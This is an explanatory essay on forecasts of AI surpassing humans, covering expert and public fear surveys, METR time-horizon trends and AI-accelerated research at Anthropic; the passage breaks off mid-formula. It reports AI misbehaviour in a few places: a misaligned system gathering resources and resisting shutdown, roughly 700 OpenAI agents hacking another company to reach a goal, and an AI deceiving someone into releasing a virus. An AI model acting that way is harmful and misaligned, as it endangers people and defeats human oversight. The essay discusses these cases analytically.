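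The same correction doesn't apply to robotics. Researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve at writing, programming and reasoning, but between 2016 and 2023 they moved their dates for machines doing the work of truck drivers and surgeons later. If the same errors continue, machines will surpass people at mental work earlier than researchers forecast in the surveys, and manual work may take longer.

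## Who fears being surpassed, and what the surveys measure

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The public worries more about jobs. More than half of Americans say AI is likely to destroy humanity when a pollster asks them directly, but few mention extinction when asked to name a danger themselves.

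### Four different fears

People who dislike the idea of being surpassed may fear for their work, their control over machines, their survival or their standing as the most capable beings on Earth. Superior machines would not by themselves cause any of these losses, except in the narrow sense that people would no longer rank first.

Whether people keep their work depends on the price, number and skill of the machines. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while a person gives up only a fifth of a report. People therefore have what economists call a comparative advantage in cooking, and while machines are scarce, their owners do best by having them write reports and paying people to cook.

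Comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage people can live on. Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's cooking in six minutes. If manufacturers can build as many of these machines as anyone wants, nobody will pay the person more for that hour than it costs to run a machine for six minutes. The fear of losing work therefore depends heavily on the forecast's premise that there will be enough robots.

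Chess programs have beaten the best human players for two decades without gaining power over anyone. People lose control if machines act against their wishes, or if people hand over decisions and cannot take them back. Extinction requires still more, because someone or something must be able to kill everyone and have either a reason to do it or no reason to avoid it.

People who are surpassed may not lose much that matters to them besides first place. Chess, for example, stayed popular after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. People can also lose standing without losing their jobs, as a mathematician could feel obsolete while still drawing a salary. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) pairs this much milder fear with extinction in its title.

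### How superior ability could lead to disaster

The main argument that greater ability makes disaster more likely starts from the fact that developers can train an AI system to pursue a goal but cannot yet make sure it is exactly the goal they intended. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. People can correct a weak system that does this, but they may fail to correct one that is better than they are at planning, persuasion and hacking, and the same mistake can then be catastrophic.

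The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives an example of the first part of this argument. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The incident shows that agents may use harmful means to reach a goal that people gave them. It is much weaker evidence that they could resist people who were trying to stop them.

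Machines could also gain control because people give it to them. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly leave decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. As machines improve, delegating to them becomes more attractive, and taking the decisions back would become harder.

Critics reply that a program still has to act on the physical world, however well it thinks. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, responds to the suggestion that an AI could design a virus to kill everyone. He compares making such a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. Each step has to happen in the right order and at the right temperature, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing.

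People who fear extinction do not think the machine would need a robot body. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that the AI could use an automated biological laboratory. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, as saying that AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people".

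Xing's objection is strong against today's systems and the earliest predicted dates. It is weaker against the forecast itself, because a machine that exceeded humans in nearly all abilities would also be better than biologists at getting the steps right. The machine would still have to wait for cells to grow and experiments to finish, which would give people some time to notice.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the prediction. If everyone died, no one would be left to confirm it. But researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether models deceive their users or interfere with attempts to shut them down, and whether this becomes more common as models improve.

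### What AI researchers fear

AI Impacts has asked researchers the same question in several of its surveys. They estimate the chance that advances in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as worded in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The answers therefore cover more than extinction, since disempowerment would include a world in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost their say over the future. The question includes no deadline for either outcome.

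In 2024 the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, according to Portfolio. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean rose much less, from 16.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when only a few of them change their answers.

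The answers also suggest that most researchers do not think being surpassed has to end in catastrophe. In 2023, their averaged forecasts gave an 80% chance of HLMI by 2110. Even if every catastrophe they had in mind came after machines had surpassed people, the chance of catastrophe once that had happened would be

16.2% ÷ 80% ≈ 20%

This is a rough upper limit because it combines averages from two questions. Some of the catastrophes could happen without HLMI, for example if people used a less capable AI to make a weapon, and that would lower the figure.

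Researchers are more often concerned about what people will do with AI than about AI with badly chosen goals. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information over the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, but 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

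For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about a wider range of harms. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that the study came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the experts worked in 37 countries. Assuming nobody takes further precautions, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

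A "catastrophe" here can be much less severe than extinction. More than a million deaths, or about one person in 8,300, would qualify. So would a loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold lower than the damage done by Hurricane Katrina. Severe civilisation-wide damage to democracy or privacy would also count.

The experts gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to catastrophes caused by dangerous capabilities in AI systems, such as skill at deception or hacking. This category covers accidents and deliberate misuse as well as systems that pursue the wrong goals. The experts estimated that five risks, including inequality and unemployment, would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if companies and governments took practical precautions.

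It would be a mistake to turn these figures into one overall probability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks overlap, so the true total could be far lower. The calculation also makes it doubtful that the experts meant each 10% literally. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the definitions could push a risk above or below 10%. They mention an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

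The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers is much weaker evidence. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half the researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. If that was the Cybernews poll, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even for a random sample, so a narrow majority in the poll could easily be a minority among all researchers.

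### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

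Other prominent researchers agreed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an influential writer on AI safety, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him.

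On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing for controlling the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed it. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction but was worried about losing the AI race. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues.

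Hubinger's estimate is close to the median in the 2024 survey, but it is far more alarming because it covers only extinction, and only within ten years. It is also a personal judgement, and people who resign in protest or speak out in public are probably more worried than their colleagues, so their statements do not show what the typical employee of an AI company believes. They do show that some of the people with the best access to unreleased models take the risk of extinction seriously, even though their careers depend on building those models.

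Much of their fear concerns the speed of progress rather than the speed of circuits. Coxon warned of systems that could "revolutionize any field overnight". Field and colleagues had interviewed 25 researchers a year earlier, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same possibility, which Good raised in 1965. Its co-authors include Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

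### What the public fears

In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 and asked them to choose their worries from a list of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64% of them, becoming unable to think without AI worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. Job loss was the most common fear in every state and in both main political parties. Respondents chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

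The fear of becoming dependent on AI is the closest of these to a fear of losing human standing, though it is about people's abilities declining rather than machines' abilities improving. This fear seems to be mostly about the future. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependence said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who did not worry about it.

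Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, especially young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 58% to 63%. Someone close to retirement may expect fewer jobs without worrying about their own, so these figures do not directly measure fear.

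Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes another survey, in which Anthropic questioned nearly 11,000 people. Respondents expected AI to make work more productive but also to hurt people in the jobs most exposed to it. Many worried about younger generations.

Americans' general unease about AI has grown little, if at all, in the past year. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 50% in June 2025, and the two-point rise since then is small enough to be chance. Pew finished its latest survey more than two months before Coxon resigned.

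### Whether fear rises with expected capability

If people fear AI because they expect it to surpass them, those who expect the most progress should be the most afraid. The evidence is mixed. Among AI researchers, expected progress and fear both rose between 2023 and 2024. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved five years earlier, and their mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or disempowerment rose by about two percentage points. Two surveys are not enough to establish that one change caused the other.

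Experts expected more progress from AI than the public did in these surveys, but they worried less about it. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected. In a Pew comparison, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that 56% of the public worried about job losses from AI, compared with 25% of experts. AI experts have good reason to feel secure, since AI has so far created well-paid work for them.

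People who use AI heavily also worry less than people who avoid it. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Using AI may reassure people by showing them its weaknesses, but it is just as possible that optimistic people start using it sooner. Anthropic allows for both explanations.

People who already use AI, however, are more worried if it affects their work more. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), users of its model Claude whose work had sped up most expressed more concern that AI would displace workers, and so did those in the occupations most exposed to it.

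These findings are compatible, because people who have never used AI may worry about it in general, while those who see it do an hour of their own work in a minute have a specific reason to worry. To test this properly, a pollster would have to ask the same people twice, a few years apart, what they expect AI to be able to do and how much they fear it.

### How the question changes the answer

The answers in the two YouGov surveys from late 2025 depended heavily on the question. In October, more than half of respondents said that AI was likely to destroy humanity. A month or two later, Anthropic asked which harms people were personally concerned by, and a majority said they were "not worried" about each of the 20 harms except job loss, dependence and misinformation. Fewer than half were therefore worried about AI "going rogue", even counting those who were only "somewhat worried".

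The comparison suggests that many people will call a disaster likely without feeling worried about it, although going rogue and destroying humanity are different events and the two samples were not identical. Some respondents may be expressing a general dislike of AI, or agreeing with something they have heard often, rather than estimating a probability.

Changes in wording can also look like changes of opinion. Between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after the researchers' warnings, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. Of these, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, though only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. SmarterArticles takes the 63% as a sign that the warnings had increased public fear. But people can see a "moderate risk" of something without thinking it "somewhat likely", so the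 ten-point difference from YouGov's 53% may come entirely from the wording.

The share of the public that thinks extinction is likely is not comparable with the probability researchers give it. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks it will probably not happen, and might well answer "not very likely" in a YouGov poll.

Wording affects researchers' answers too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. The median answer was 5% for a question about AI advances in general, but 10% for one limited to catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI. The general question covers every case in the narrower one, so its answer should have been at least as high. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual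 contradicted themselves. Describing a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an audience at Harvard University that answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before a discussion of the subject. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023, but people who choose to attend such a discussion are not typical.

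Few respondents mention extinction when surveys use open questions, which avoid suggesting an answer. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers cited by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still be more concerned about a problem they consider certain. The public responds similarly. Yam told Wiblin that people who have to name the biggest risks themselves tend to mention personal and social decline, not catastrophe.

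SmarterArticles also points to how little people do about the danger. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a march in London that its organisers called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. Low turnout is some evidence that the belief is shallow, though people may also stay at home because they think protest is useless. The article also cites the absence of AI from the 16 national problems in Gallup's March 2026 survey of Americans' worries, but this is weaker evidence because Gallup wrote the list and respondents could not choose AI.

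### Fear of robots and of fast machines

In 2012, interviewers for the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys asked people across the European Union for their general view of robots, and 70% had a positive view. In 2017, when the question also covered AI, 61% did. In both years, about seven in ten agreed that such machines steal people's jobs, so many Europeans must have held both opinions.

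In *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee used a survey that asked 1,541 American adults how afraid they were of robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, AI itself, and people trusting AI to do work. About 26% were afraid or very afraid on average across the four. Those people also tended to be more afraid of unemployment and loneliness, which suggests that some of their fear came from a more general anxiety.

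Liang and Lee combined the four answers into one score, so their main result does not separate fear of a machine's body from fear of its decisions or its effect on jobs. Most recent surveys ask about "AI", and respondents may picture either a chatbot or a humanoid. None of the surveys described here asks whether people fear machines because they think fast. The closest is Anthropic's finding about Claude users whose work had sped up, but that concerns how long a task takes with AI, which depends on how well the model does it as well as how fast it runs.

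A pollster could separate these fears by describing a different machine to each of three random groups. The first machine thinks as well as a person but a thousand times faster, the second thinks better than a person but at human speed, and the third has the first machine's abilities and a robot body. If the groups were equally afraid, neither speed nor a robot body would explain much of the fear.

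## The arguments for years, decades, centuries or never

The best evidence that machines will surpass humans within years is how fast AI is improving at work done on computers, including AI research. Almost none of that evidence concerns physical work. Forecasts that it will take decades mostly extrapolate the growth of computing power, and they have a poor record. Progress since 2012 has weakened the main arguments that it will take centuries, and the arguments that it will never happen rest on doubtful assumptions.

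### How long a task AI can finish

METR estimates a model's time horizon from tasks that skilled people have also done. It records how long the people took, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in a person's time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

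When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By spring 2026, the best model's horizon was at least 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

Extending this trend gives early dates. In April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so a year-long task is between ten and eleven doublings away. AI would reach that length in the autumn of 2029 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in the spring of 2032 if it doubled every seven. A target of three years of work instead of one would add only about six months at the faster rate, so the doubling time matters much more than the target.

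The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates for it about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 in Kokotajlo's case. By August they preferred other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any horizon would be long enough.

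METR is cautious about the measure too, and warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Models did badly on the tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason may be how developers train them. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a computer can easily score a program or a calculation, but not the choice of a new research direction.

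### What a doubling means in ordinary work

A short doubling time can come from a modest improvement. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers rate AI's answers to realistic tasks from their own kind of job, and collected more than 60,000 ratings. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without changes. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person 1.5 hours rose from about 60% to just over 70%.

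In these data, the length of a task made little difference. A task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. On such a flat curve, a small rise in success moves the horizon a long way. Mertens and colleagues measured success in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds by 0.081, while going from 60% to 70% raises them by

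ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) − ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.44

That is enough to offset 5.4 doublings. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate therefore grew about 43-fold in 15 months, with a doubling time of less than three months. A worker who used these models would have noticed only one more acceptable answer in every ten.

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to succeed at 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030, and to beat the average worker at 78% to 91%. They regard this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. They selected tasks that a language model had judged suitable for AI, and left out purely physical ones. Even at 97%, an AI that did 20 tasks a day would get at least one wrong on almost half of days.

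AI models look less capable in tests on real work than on benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam makes a broader case against the short dates. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models can complete only much shorter tasks in real research than in METR's tests. At OpenAI, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the difference to METR's need for tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, since most real work is messier. He had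 no comparable data from Anthropic, the source of the strongest evidence of faster progress.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, extending past trends will give dates that are too late. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this speedup. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure it by studying the test scores of unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks.

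According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), one index of test scores put the speed-up at 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.7 times.

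The estimate depends heavily on which models and tests it includes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the tests, and 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, after which progress continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that less likely, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing it could help others go faster.

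In informal polls, employees reported a much larger effect, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would speed up less than its staff. By Amdahl's law, if AI made half of a research project 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times faster.

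In a small experiment that didn't rely on people's impressions, METR gave participants eight hours to make an AI training program run faster and assigned each either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. However, the experiment covered only one task, and a computer could measure success on it exactly.

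Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it was less certain. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

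On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to build rather than models it had observed. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall direction. Neither statement shows that AI has doubled the pace of research for any length of time.

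Even a real doubling might not lead to an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes k times as much research. Each doubling then takes k ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and k is 1.5, the next two take 9 and 6¾ months. In this model, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so some other limit would have to stop the process. If k is 3, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI does more and more of the research.

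Nobody has a reliable value for k. METR saw nothing in Anthropic's algorithms, computing power or data that would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

METR's report led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

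The group had changed its dates several times before. Its first scenario, AI 2027, had AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes. A revised model gave much later dates in December 2025, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*

| Published | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | Early 2028 |
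| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (whole group) | 2027 |

The rows cover different milestones and forecasters, so they do not form a single series. But Lifland moved his own date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months, mostly because of one report about one company. Forecasters should change their minds in response to new evidence, but after such a large change, his date could easily move back.

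For the November forecast, the group compared several methods. One extrapolated AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, and gave a date of July or September 2027. Another extrapolated how much faster employees said they worked, and gave mid-2028. The group's main model simulates many futures, and the forecasters kept only those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher existed by February 2027.

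The methods roughly agree, but several of them start from the same information about Anthropic, so those would all be wrong if it were misleading. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the main model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7. This could mean that progress is faster than the forecasters thought, METR's estimate is too high, or the model has a flaw that also makes its later predictions unreliable. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a flaw but reached no firm conclusion.

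By other measures, progress has been slower than in the original scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. By contrast, METR's estimate of the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks the group's forecast is slightly too fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

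The group's dates also assume that companies will not deliberately slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delay. Even if it is real, a six-week delay would barely change a forecast measured in years.

### Which of these measures include physical work

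An AI could meet every milestone in the AI Futures table by working on a computer. Only a few recent results involve robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, the test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, which was released about ten weeks earlier. Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes a video in which the model directs real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts with 96% success in a test on working Mercedes-Benz factory lines.

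| Measure | Recent result | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Doubling about every four months | None |
| Pace of improvement at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate | None |
| Workers' ratings (Mertens and colleagues) | Over 70% success on 1.5-hour tasks | Purely physical tasks left out |
| RoboDojo | 64.9% | Simulated robot arms |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz | 96% | Real robots, one kind of job |

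The jump on RoboDojo is the best sign that progress in general-purpose models can carry over to robots, because Anthropic says Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks it had never trained on. But RoboDojo uses a simulated arm, so the result doesn't show how a real one would handle wear or avoid breaking dishes. The Mercedes-Benz result is more realistic but covers a much narrower job, and at 96% the robot would still fail on 40 of every 1,000 parts. Neither result comes close to showing that robots can do most manual jobs. The case for machines surpassing people within years is therefore much stronger for mental work alone than for mental and manual work together.

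### Decades: extrapolating from hardware

People who forecast decades have usually started with the hardware. Moravec calculated in 2008 that a typical personal computer needed to be 10,000 times more powerful to match a brain, and he allowed 20 to 30 years for this. A 10,000-fold increase is about 13.3 doublings, which would take 20 years at one doubling every 18 months and 27 years at one every two years.

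Moravec expected robots to reach the level of lizards, then mice, then monkeys before they matched humans. By 2010, a robot with the computing power of a lizard, 20 billion instructions per second, would vacuum, dust, deliver parcels and take out the rubbish. A mouse-like generation would learn from rewards, and a monkey-like one would rehearse tasks in simulation. Developers now use both methods to train robots, so he was right about much of how robots would learn.

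He underestimated the computing power the chores would need. The $1,600 graphics card of 2022 does about 4,000 times as many operations per second as his lizard robot, yet robots in 2026 still fail at many simple chores in unfamiliar homes. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, developers now have enough to begin his test of whether some skill stays out of robots' reach. Robots' failures so far do not mean they have failed that test, because matching the brain may take a thousand times more computing power than he thought, and developers have had suitable hardware for only a few years.

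Giorgio Buttazzo, an Italian computer engineer, extrapolated memory instead. In 2001 he estimated that simulating the brain's synapses would take 5 million gigabytes, and fitted a formula to the memory of personal computers over the previous 20 years:

bytes = 10^((year − 1966) ÷ 4)

The formula reaches 5 million gigabytes in 2029, the year he gave as a possible date for conscious machines. It also predicts that an ordinary computer in 2026 would have a million gigabytes of memory, while most have 16 or 32. The formula had matched two decades of data, but after 25 years its prediction was more than 30,000 times too high.

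Some other predictions have done little better. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 was an early artificial neuron that could learn. In *Rise of artificial general intelligence*, Buttazzo (2023) recalls that Rosenblatt presented it as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

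| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer becomes world chess champion (Simon and Allen Newell, 1958) | 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Machines can do any human work (Simon, 1965) | 1985 | Not yet |
| $1,000 buys as many calculations a second as the brain, by his own estimate (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2019 | In 2022, $1,600 bought less than 1/200 of that |
| Superhuman intelligence (Vinge, 1993) | 2023 | Not yet |
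| Lizard-like robots that do simple chores (Moravec, 2008) | 2010 | Robot vacuum cleaners work, but general-purpose robots are unreliable |
| Machines match human intelligence (Kurzweil) | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Robots with human intellectual abilities (Moravec) | 2040 | Not yet due |

These failures are a good reason to distrust precise dates, but not to conclude that the events will never happen. A computer did beat the world chess champion, though 29 years later than predicted. Kurzweil's date of 2029 looked extreme when he proposed it, but it is now later than some forecasters' dates for AI that can do all white-collar work. The predictions about robots have fared worst. As Moravec acknowledged in Scientific American, experts in the 1950s expected robots to clean floors, mow lawns and eliminate drudgery within a decade or two.

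Hardware forecasts leave out the time it takes to find the right software, but the history of neural networks partly supports them. Researchers had an effective way to train networks with several layers by 1986. The method first won the main image recognition competition in 2012, after graphics chips had become cheap enough to train much larger networks. In that case most of the idea existed long before the hardware, so the growth of computing power was a useful guide to when it would succeed. Computing power may not be enough for robots, which also need data about touch and force that nobody has collected on a large scale.

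### Centuries: slow progress and growing complexity

The economist Robin Hanson arrived at centuries by asking experts about the past instead of the future. In 2012 he described how he asked AI researchers he met, each with at least twenty years' experience, how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5% to 10%, and most had not noticed progress speeding up. If f is the share of the distance covered in twenty years and progress stays steady, the time remaining is

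20 × (1 − f) ÷ f

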